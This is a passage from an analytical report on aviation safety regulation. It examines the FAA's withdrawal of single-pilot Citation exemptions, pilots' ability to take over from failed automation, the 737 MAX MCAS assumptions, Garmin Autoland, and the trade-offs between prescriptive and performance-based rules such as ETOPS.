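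The exemptions came with conditions. Australia's regulator, CASA (2011), based its permission on the original American exemption and limited it to private flights. It required a headset-type microphone, a three-axis autopilot able to fly an approach, a flight director and a control-wheel switch for identifying the aircraft to radar. Pilots also had to have completed training and a flight test within the previous 25 months.

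A later American exemption, from 2015, required at least 1,000 flight hours, including 500 in turbine aircraft and 50 at night, according to a summary in Sprinkle's *CESSNA 550 Citation II Weight And Balance*. It also excluded charter flights.

These conditions replaced one easily checked rule with several that are harder to check. Checking whether a lone pilot is properly qualified means examining the logbook, the training provider's records and the work of whoever tested the pilot.

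### Thirteen of fourteen

The FAA eventually gave exemptions to training providers, which trained and tested pilots and then endorsed their logbooks. In 2024 it began a review after learning that some providers were training pilots under another organisation's exemption. The FAA found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper tests by examiners, some of whom had falsified records.

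The FAA rescinded or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 providers working under Part 61, its rules on pilot certificates. Some had broken the conditions, and others had not answered the FAA's requests for information. The count excludes formal training centres under other parts of the rules, and it measures providers' conduct, not how well their pilots flew.

The FAA also objected to how the exemption was structured. The pilot needed relief from the two-pilot rule, but the training provider held the exemption and had no further involvement after the training. If the FAA cancelled the exemption, the pilot might not find out and could go on flying illegally. Regardless of the accident data, this is a reason to change who holds the exemption, but it does not by itself show that one pilot is unsafe.

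The breaches are also relevant to airliners, because an eMCO flight would depend on pilots observing conditions such as a recovery period after sleep. Participants found that condition hard to follow even while researchers were watching. Airlines have closer supervision than private jet owners, and an airline holding the permission would remain responsible for its pilots, but a safety case still has to consider whether people will follow its conditions years later.

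### What the accident rate compares

The FAA reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that, among Citations flown by one pilot, Part 25 models had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 models. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison does not directly measure the effect of removing the second one.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the evidence differently at an industry convention in October. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), he said accident data showed that single-pilot flights under the exemption had more than twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights. That comparison would directly test the effect of crew size, but the FAA's published notice does not include it.

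The published comparison could support Bedford's version if Part 23 jets with one pilot are as safe as Part 25 jets with two, as the FAA assumed in 1984. Part 25 jets with one pilot would then have twice the accident rate of the same jets with two. But the FAA's assumption rested only on a lack of data showing a difference, and its newer comparison group includes the Mustang and CitationJet families, which did not exist in 1984.

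AVweb points out that the FAA calculated the accident rate per aircraft rather than per flight hour. An aircraft that flies more has more opportunities to crash. In an invented example, each group has 200 aircraft, and over ten years the Part 25 group has 12 accidents and the Part 23 group has six.

| Hours per aircraft each year | Part 25 accidents per 100,000 hours | Part 23 accidents per 100,000 hours |
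|---|---|---|
| Part 25 flies 300, Part 23 flies 150 | 2 | 2 |
| Both fly 200 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Part 25 flies 150, Part 23 flies 300 | 4 | 1 |

The rate per aircraft is twice as high in every row, but the rate per hour ranges from the same to four times as high. Using flight hours could weaken or strengthen the FAA's case. Older jets often fly less than newer ones, so the per-aircraft figure would understate the difference, but the FAA would need flight-hour data to show this.

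The number of accidents also matters. If the two groups were equally safe, the Part 25 group would still have at least 12 of 18 accidents about 12% of the time by chance. A split of 60 to 30 has the same ratio, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The FAA's notice gives a ratio but not the accident counts.

The type of aircraft could also explain part of the difference. The Part 25 jets are older designs on average and may have less helpful avionics. If they are harder for one person to fly, that would support keeping the second pilot on those models, but if the cause is age or maintenance, a second pilot might make little difference.

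Poor training also complicates the comparison. In May 2025, a Citation flown by a lone pilot crashed near San Diego, killing six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. Six months earlier, an examiner employed by an exemption holder had tested the pilot improperly. Investigators had not determined the cause when the FAA published its decision, so flying alone, inadequate preparation or something else could have caused the crash.

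The other accident the FAA cited is weaker evidence about the exemptions, because the flight broke the ordinary two-pilot rule. In December 2025, a Citation II crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven people on board. AIN (2026) reports that the person in the second pilot's seat had about 175 flight hours, all in single-engine aeroplanes, and was not qualified for the role. A column by AIN (2026) lists at least three other recent accidents with unqualified crews, two of them fatal. The rule requires a qualified second pilot, so an inspector cannot confirm compliance just by counting the people in the cockpit.

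Even a very experienced pilot can be incapacitated. In 2023, a Citation V crashed after its pilot stopped answering controllers. He had reported 34,500 flight hours, including 850 in the Citation 500 series, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

### The operators' objections

The FAA released its decision on 25 September 2026, and it took effect four days later. Business aviation groups objected that the agency had not told affected operators directly, and that it was punishing those who followed the conditions along with those who broke them.

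AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that the National Business Aviation Association and Citation Jet Pilots, a group of owners and pilots, asked for a pause of at least 90 days. They wanted the accident data and a joint working group to look for alternatives, and argued that the FAA could still act against particular offenders during the pause. Citation Jet Pilots also filed freedom of information requests for the data.

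Their request for the data is reasonable, because the accident comparison can't be checked without it. Their case for keeping the exemptions is weaker, because applicants bear the burden of proof and the operators have not published figures showing that flying these jets alone is as safe as flying them with two pilots. A pause would also have left lone pilots flying while the agency doubted the training some of them had received.

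After the decision, a proper test taken under an exemption can still count towards acting as pilot in command with a qualified second pilot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*.

Bedford conceded in October that the FAA might have worked better with the industry, and said discussions could continue. The operators propose combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. Bedford called the idea interesting. If the certificate approved the modified jet for one pilot, its owner would no longer need an exemption from the two-pilot limitation. To get that approval, the applicant would have to show that one person could handle the workload, much as manufacturers do under section 25.1523.

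That would move the argument from training providers' paperwork to the cockpit, although the pilot's training would still matter. The FAA had announced no policy change or timetable by late October, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*. Comparing accident rates per flight hour for the same Citation models flown by one and by two properly qualified pilots would help settle whether the second pilot makes the difference.

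## Can people take over when the rules assume they will?

Both prescriptive and performance-based rules often depend on people taking over from automation. A two-pilot rule puts people at the controls partly so that they can step in when the automation fails, and a safety case can claim numerical credit for their ability to do so. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes the pilot at present as always in command and trained to take over if a system such as automatic landing fails. The *r* in the earlier recovery formula is how often such takeovers work.

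### Four steps

Suppose the automatic throttle stops holding an airliner's speed during an approach. To take over, a pilot has to:

1. detect that the speed is falling
2. understand that the throttle has stopped controlling it
3. decide whether to add power and continue, or abandon the landing
4. act, by adding enough power and holding the nose at the right angle.

*User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2021), a review of research on flight deck automation, describes a similar division that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000. They divided a job into gathering information, combining it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and used this to describe which parts a machine takes over. When the machine fails, the person has to take those parts back.

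A takeover succeeds only if every step does. If a pilot gets through each of the four steps 97 times in 100, the whole takeover works about 89 times in 100. To reach the 99% recovery rate in the earlier example, the pilot would have to get through each step about 99.75% of the time. A pilot who is slow to detect the problem also has less time left to understand it.

Long monitoring, surprise and lost practice tend to weaken different steps.

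| Step | Long monitoring | Surprise | Lost practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Attention drifts when the display is nearly always normal | One loud alarm can hide a quieter clue | Instrument scanning holds up fairly well |
| Understand | The pilot has not followed what the automation was doing | The failure does not match what the pilot expected | Diagnosis and keeping track of position get harder |
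| Decide | Late detection leaves less time | The pilot may choose the first procedure that seems to fit | Rarely used options come to mind slowly |
| Act | The pilot has to get the feel of the controls again | Pilots may skip steps or overcorrect | Hand-flying becomes less precise |

The lone pilots in EASA's simulator study who thought they had briefly fallen asleep are an extreme case of failing at the first step.

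Pilots get little practice on the job at handling rare failures. An airline pilot who flies 900 hours a year for 30 years logs 27,000 hours. If the automation fails in a particular way once in 10 million hours, about one such pilot in 370 will see it happen. The rest can practice handling it only in a simulator, and only if someone thought to include it in the training.

### What the experiments measured

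Despite their number, recent experiments on AI and automation aids are of limited help in judging whether people can take over. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* describes a test of AI at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, with 11 experts, mostly instructors, averaging 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students about to join a control centre. The researchers looked at workload, acceptance and willingness to use the system. These measures can't establish how often controllers recover from a tool's errors, because a controller could find the tool easy to use and welcome it, yet still miss its one wrong recommendation.

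*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* comes closer. Participants managed a simulated sector with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. They worked for eight minutes with extra automation, including a tool that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds, then eight minutes with ordinary tools, then eight with the extra automation malfunctioning. This is a demanding test of coping with faulty automation in heavy traffic, but eight minutes is too short to create the boredom of a long shift. Because the malfunctions came last, fatigue and practice could also have affected the results.

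For *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, researchers at the University of Western Australia recruited 204 students and gave half of them automation that did more of the work than the other half's. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them on and intervened in conflicts, and they received a small payment for good performance. A sample of that size can reveal differences that a sample of 21 controllers could not, but students lack a controller's training and the habits formed over years of trusting a system.

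Surprise is also hard to produce in a laboratory. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, each trainee flew three simulated flights of about 20 minutes, one of which had no unexpected event. In another, the display system failed during level flight. The researchers varied the order of the flights so that practice would not favour one condition, but a trainee whose display has just failed may expect another problem on the next flight.

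For airline pilots, the clearest numbers still come from older studies, none of which involved AI.

Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and then tested them in a simulator on expected and unexpected stalls. The pilots had more trouble following the steps they had just practised when the stall surprised them. This matters for safety cases because most simulator checks test pilots who know a failure is coming.

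*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which is about keeping people able to check automated work, cites two studies of hand-flying. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested 66 professional pilots and found that several aspects of their manual flying were related to how much they had recently flown by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only basic instrument indications. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. An airline therefore can't assume that a captain with 15,000 hours will fly accurately when the autopilot disconnects.

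Casner and colleagues (2014) found more reassuring results for hand-flying but worse ones for thinking. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation was available. Instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The findings are compatible, because long-haul pilots may fly a less tidy approach and still land safely. Precise control does not prevent a pilot who misreads the situation from flying in the wrong direction.

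Xu reached a similar conclusion from a survey of more than 5,000 pilots, 105 incident reports and simulator data from the 747-400. Pilots knew how to operate the automation at a basic level and made mistakes mainly when they had to choose a rule or reason about an unfamiliar state. Xu blames training that teaches pilots which buttons to press but too little about how to choose a suitable level of automation when something unusual happens.

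Xu also cites a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload, but reduced people's awareness of the situation and their manual skill. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation" had predicted this in 1983. It argued that as a machine improves, its supervisor becomes less attentive and gets less practice, and has a harder job when the machine fails. Intermediate automation offers a partial remedy. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people kept more of their awareness with it than with full automation.

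Regulators have been slow to measure how well pilots can take over from automation. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well airline pilots monitored automation and flew by hand.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor on one side of the aircraft measured too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five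 seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, be able to counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and immediately relieve the heavy control forces. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor.

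On that basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which on the severity scale described earlier allowed it to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure condition. The ban on any single failure causing a catastrophe did not apply either, because nobody had classified the hazard as catastrophic. The assumption about the pilots thus determined how strict the equipment standard was, and one faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

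Boeing checked the assumption with pilots in a simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to the movement regardless of the cause. The tests did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that one would set off. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the same classification.

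The FAA approved the analysis under a system of delegation, which authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. This saves the FAA from duplicating the manufacturer's expertise, but leaves it dependent on what those employees pass on. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. The assumed response time was about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

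### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with a sensor on the left reading about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, warning of a stall that wasn't happening, and the speed and height displays on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew countered it several times before they noticed a pattern, and the captain then turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight.

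A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning with the same fault. They too countered the first movements, then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. In the six minutes after they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew corrected each movement until the last few, which they only partly countered. All 189 people on board died.

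On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to a reading 59 degrees above the right one shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. By then the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told crews to leave the stabiliser switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The pilots discussed the switches and moved them to cutout within the first few MCAS activations. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser motor was apparently on again, since the recorder shows two brief nose-up commands from the pilots. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

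The first Lion Air crew completed all four steps after a delay. The second detected all the movements and had the manual skill to counter them, but never traced them to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew understood enough to choose the right switches, but using them no longer restored normal control. A single figure for "pilot response" would hide these differences, and a designer would fix each problem differently.

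None of the three crews responded as the safety assessment assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had faced multiple alarms and alerts at once, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB compared their confusion with that of the pilots of an Air France Airbus lost over the Atlantic in 2009, who received a succession of failure messages that did not help them identify the cause, blocked speed sensors.

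### The recommendations and the changes since

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They covered four matters:

- Boeing should reassess the assumed pilot responses on the 737 MAX with all the alerts that a failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Makers of other large aircraft should do the same, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators why.
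- The FAA should develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilot response, and then write them into its regulations and guidance.
- The FAA should set design standards for systems that show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts sound together, and then require such systems.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry concluded that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design.

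Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts once for each genuine event instead of repeatedly, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training before it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. Most of these changes reduce *f*, the rate at which the automation fails, or make failures milder. That is sensible because engineers can verify the sensor comparison far more easily than they can verify how thousands of pilots will react.

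Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The law gave the FAA more control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. In 2024, the FAA issued the new system safety circular described earlier.

The fourth matter, crew alerting, has gone less smoothly. The Act barred the FAA from certifying large aircraft without a modern crew alerting system after December 2022. Boeing's 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. These changes would have helped the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews, but they address the failures in those crashes more than the general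 problem of competing alerts.

### Automation that assumes nobody can help

In 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots stopped answering controllers, and the aircraft flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board. Nobody on board could take over because everyone was unconscious. That accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet.

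The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways the system can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft, and activate if the pilot doesn't respond to its checks. It can also activate after an automatic emergency descent if the pilot doesn't respond. Once activated, it broadcasts a Mayday and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, wind and runway length, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

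It also has serious limits. It doesn't avoid other aircraft, check for closed runways or follow a controller's route changes, and it isn't linked to the collision avoidance system. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns. It can't abandon a landing and try again.

Garmin argued to regulators that an aircraft without a working pilot will probably crash anyway, so an imperfect automatic landing system is much better than none. The FAA and EASA largely agreed, and certified Garmin's Autoland to lower reliability standards than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three independent sets of key equipment. A hypothetical example shows when this lower standard is reasonable. Suppose Autoland fails once in 100 landings. It would then safely land 99 of 100 flights with an unconscious pilot. But if a conscious crew would lose the aircraft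 only once in 1,000 emergencies, handing control to Autoland would make a crash ten times as likely.

The first Autoland landing in a real emergency involved a conscious crew. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically, and the pilots left them on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had gone. The operator said they were ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

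The system incorrectly announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. The pilots could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland, and the tower treated the aircraft as one without a radio and closed the airport to other landings. The flight manual for this model limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation. The operator relied on the captain's authority under section 91.3 to break rules in an emergency.

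Certification of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would be alert and respond at once, while certification of Autoland assumed that they could do nothing. In both cases, real crews didn't match the assumption. The King Air pilots ended up monitoring a system that nobody had designed for them to monitor. The manual described it only briefly and didn't mention that it couldn't go around, and The Air Current found no clear evidence that any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots supervising it. If the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed.

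Anna Dietrich, a consultant on certification and autonomy, told the outlet that automating a whole function is generally safer than sharing it, because it removes the chance of misunderstanding between person and machine. This is a good argument for Autoland when the pilot is unconscious, but it is weaker when a capable pilot on board can press the disconnect button, because the function is then shared again.

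AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA said it was investigating and that the NTSB was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026, so the public account of the pilots' reasoning still comes from their employer. Garmin said it was revisiting some of its assumptions.

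More than 2,500 aircraft across over 15 models now have Garmin Autoland (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), but Daleo (2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*) counted only one real-world activation. That activation succeeded, but with a single attempt, the failure rate could be as high as 95% at 95% confidence. The case for the system therefore rests almost entirely on Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis.

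### Rescues that nobody counts

Pilots also save flights from failures that no designer planned for. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst and destroyed all three hydraulic systems, leaving the normal flight controls useless. The crew, helped by an instructor who happened to be on board, steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing. Other pilots later tried to repeat the landing in a simulator and couldn't do it safely.

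In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus just after take-off from New York, and the captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people survived. In the NTSB's simulator reconstructions, some pilots who turned back the moment the birds struck reached a runway. When a pilot first waited 35 seconds to allow for the middle two steps of a takeover, recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the aircraft crashed. This more realistic test vindicated the captain's decision to land on the river.

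Famous cases show that such rescues happen, but not how often. The best attempt at an estimate is a NASA study, Holbrook and colleagues (2019), which used observations suggesting that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Airlines made about 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, which implies some 49 million flights with a malfunction. There were 388 accidents in that period. If human error played a part in 80% of them, crews handled about 157,000 malfunctions for each accident involving human error.

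That ratio exaggerates the number of rescues, because most malfunctions are minor and many have a checklist that a computer could follow. But it does correct a common misreading of accident statistics. Xu reports that human error is a cause of about 70% of major accidents. Accident files don't record the accidents that people prevent, and replacing the pilot would remove the pilot's rescues along with the errors.

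A crew's successful rescue can go unnoticed, as the first Lion Air flight shows. The crew landed safely with a fault that would destroy the aircraft the next morning. The NTSB's account of what the captain reported to an engineer lists disagreeing speed and height displays and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel. It doesn't mention that the aircraft kept pushing its own nose down. If the second crew had also landed safely, the public might not have heard about MCAS that week.

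Several things keep rescues out of the record. Investigators have a duty to explain accidents and serious incidents, but not uneventful arrivals. Pilots may not report a problem they fixed, or may not realise how serious it was. The American confidential reporting system, which largely protects pilots from punishment, collects events such as pilots' mistakes. Automatic flight-data monitoring picks out aircraft that exceed a limit, so it does not flag a flight in which the pilot acts before the limit is reached.

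Automated systems also prevent accidents that go uncounted. A pilot who follows a TCAS instruction or a stall warning may never know whether the aircraft would have crashed without it. To compare how often people and machines prevent accidents, researchers would need to observe a random sample of ordinary flights, record each problem and who or what dealt with it, and then rerun the problem in a simulator without that intervention.

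## When does each kind of rule work, and can the two be combined?

Two aviation rules already set a fixed limit that an airline can earn permission to exceed. One limits how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport, and the other limits how long a pilot may work. Research on regulation in other industries helps explain why both rules are workable and why the same approach is harder to apply to people who oversee AI.

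### What each kind of rule needs

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a Harvard workshop for researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, gives an example of how much two outcome rules can differ. One rule might require a railway to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while another might require it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both let the railway choose the method, but an inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure.

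A rule that a controller "must be able to intervene in time" resembles the fire-hazard wording. A rule that controllers must cancel a wrong instruction within 20 seconds in nine trials out of ten resembles the three-foot wording. The tighter rule is easier to test, but the regulator has to know that 20 seconds and nine in ten are enough to prevent collisions. Workshop participants noted that regulators sometimes poorly understand how a threshold relates to the eventual harm.

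Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, presented a National Academies study that classifies rules by whether they command an action or a result, and by whether they address one step towards an accident or the whole problem. The examples below illustrate how the four combinations might be worded for AI on the flight deck.

| | Commands an action | Commands a result |
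|---|---|---|
| One step towards an accident | Prescriptive: a pilot approves every route change | Performance-based: pilots regain control within ten seconds in 99 trials out of 100 |
| The whole problem | Management-based: the airline runs a programme to find and reduce the AI system's risks | General duty: the airline prevents accidents involving the AI system |

Some regulators also call management-based rules "performance-based", which is confusing because an airline can run an excellent risk programme without showing that its pilots would regain control.

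Fixed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they fit some companies badly and leave little room for change. Workshop participants added that a fixed rule can obscure how much safety it provides, because nobody has had to measure it. An applicant who wants to replace the second pilot therefore has to match a level of safety that the two-pilot rule doesn't specify. The workshop also recorded the view that high stakes and a proven method favour fixed requirements, which a defender of the two-pilot rule could use in reply.

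Outcome rules work best where the regulator can measure the outcome. Smokestack emissions can be measured continuously, but an airline's risk of a crash can't be measured directly, so the regulator has to rely on predictions. Those predictions depend on assumptions about how people will react to an alarm. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company reads its own analysis too favourably. Others replied that regulators face this uncertainty whichever rule they choose, and that a formal risk estimate at least makes it visible.

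Companies can also exploit an outcome rule. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concluded that such rules work only when regulators can be sure how companies actually perform. A learned system can do better in tests than in service even if its maker is honest, because the test scenarios may resemble its training data.

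Sometimes a company meets the target honestly but creates a new danger. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) gives the example of early child-resistant medicine bottles, which were so hard to open that frustrated adults left the caps off. Similarly, American regulators first tested air bags on dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed put children and smaller adults at greater risk.

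A rule on human oversight could go wrong in the same way. If a regulator measured only how quickly pilots respond, a manufacturer could pass by sounding frequent alerts that keep pilots pressing buttons and distract them from the flight. Tests would also have to measure what pilots understood, and include ordinary pilots as well as the company's best.

For AI in general, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based rules in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too quickly for fixed designs or uniform tests. Management-based rules would instead require companies to identify risks, test for them, document what they did and keep people engaged in oversight. Studies of such rules elsewhere have found less toxic air pollution and fewer food-borne illnesses.

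Coglianese and Crum make an exception for narrow tasks, which include many aviation functions. They think it is reasonable to expect an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same test as any other brake. By the same reasoning, a regulator could set one test for every system that recommends cruising altitudes. A general-purpose assistant that answers any question a crew types would be much harder to test, so a management-based rule suits it better.

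All this advice is based on little evidence. Coglianese and his colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance-based rules with other kinds and found none. Sixteen years after they first published that search, Coglianese still described such evidence as scarce in his presentation of the National Academies study.

### When the inspectors could not judge

New Zealand's building code shows what happens when a regulator stops prescribing methods before anyone can judge the results. According to *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004), the Building Act 1991 replaced a system that reviewers had found costly and inflexible. The Act set broad objectives and let builders choose how to meet them. Owners could hire a private certifier instead of using the local council, and councils had to accept the certificates. The Act did not require inspections during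 construction.

Builders took up cheaper wall systems, including synthetic stucco and flat cladding panels. A 1995 change to the timber standard also allowed untreated pine in buildings (Mosley, 2025, *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*). Water got behind the cladding, could not drain or dry out, and rotted the frames. One estimate of the cost was NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings, and others were as high as NZ$23 billion for 89,000.

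May reports that neither councils nor private certifiers could judge the new wall systems, and that the code lacked detail on how walls should keep out moisture. Developers could build where the council was lenient, then choose between the council and a private certifier, so approval standards fell. The inquiries blamed weak accountability and poor technical controls, but still supported performance-based rules. The 2004 replacement was also performance-based but more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

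An airliner manufacturer would find it hard to shop for a lenient inspector, because a single authority approves the design. The parallel with building certification is closer for drones, because the proposed Part 108 would let manufacturers declare that they meet industry standards. The shortage of expertise applies to both airliners and drones. An FAA engineer who cannot tell whether a neural network's test data covers the conditions it will meet is in much the same position as a building certifier assessing an unfamiliar type of wall.

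Weaknesses in a rule can also take years to come to light. The first leaks appeared in the mid-1990s, but the crisis did not reach the newspapers until 2002. Mumford treats new regulatory systems as experiments and asks whether doing so would have given early warning of the code's weaknesses. Aviation has better incident reporting than house-building, but poor supervision of AI can stay hidden for just as long, because a pilot who accepts every recommendation without checking looks the same as a careful pilot until the system makes a mistake.

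### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

In 1953, when airliners had piston engines, American regulators barred twin-engine aircraft from routes that took them more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport when flying on one engine. The FAA could authorise exceptions. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the agency published guidance that let approved airlines extend the limit to 120 minutes. In 1988 it allowed up to 180 minutes. The arrangement is known as ETOPS, from "extended operations".

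The FAA put the scheme into its regulations in 2007. Approval depends on the average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over 12 months. Section 21.4 sets rates for the worldwide fleet of each aircraft-engine combination, and section 121.374 sets rates at which an individual airline must review its operations. The last column below is calculated from the worldwide rates and is not part of the rules.

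| Approved diversion time | Worldwide shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Airline's rate that triggers a review | Chance of both engines stopping, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once operators have made required improvements | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million at the 0.05 rate |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | About 1 in 420 million |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | About 1 in 900 million, for 330 minutes |

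The thresholds differ slightly for some North Pacific flights. The last column uses the shutdown rate per engine hour, *s*, and the diversion time in hours, *D*. Either engine can fail first, at a combined rate of 2*s*, and the chance that the other fails during the diversion is about *sD*, so the rate of losing both is about 2*s*²*D*. Because the shutdown rate is squared, halving it allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. A 180-minute diversion at the 0.02 rate is about half as risky as a 60-minute one at the 0.05 rate.

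The formula assumes that the engines fail independently, and the rules include fixed requirements that help keep failures independent. For example, an airline generally may not service the same critical system on both engines during one maintenance visit, because a mechanic could make the same mistake on each. The assumption can still be wrong. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost fuel over the Atlantic through a leak that followed an incorrect engine repair. The crew, who had not recognised the leak, opened a valve that let fuel from the other side flow into it. Both engines stopped, and the crew glided to the Azores and landed with all 306 people alive.

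ETOPS was workable largely because regulators chose an event they could count. Losing both engines is too rare to measure, but a single engine shutdown is unmistakable, and pilots normally land safely after one. The FAA's usual starting point was 250,000 engine hours of worldwide experience. At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, that would produce about 12 shutdowns, enough to estimate a rate.

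Workshop participants at Harvard recommended this kind of indicator, set well below the level of a disaster. Their example was the number of times a nuclear plant shuts down in a year.

Regulators also moved in stages. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before it could fly at 180. An airline that lost its approval could still fly under the older limit, on a longer route nearer to airports. A small airline with 20,000 engine hours a year reaches the 0.05 rate with a single shutdown, which may be bad luck. Exceeding the airline threshold therefore leads to an investigation and a report within 30 days, but the airline does not automatically lose its approval.

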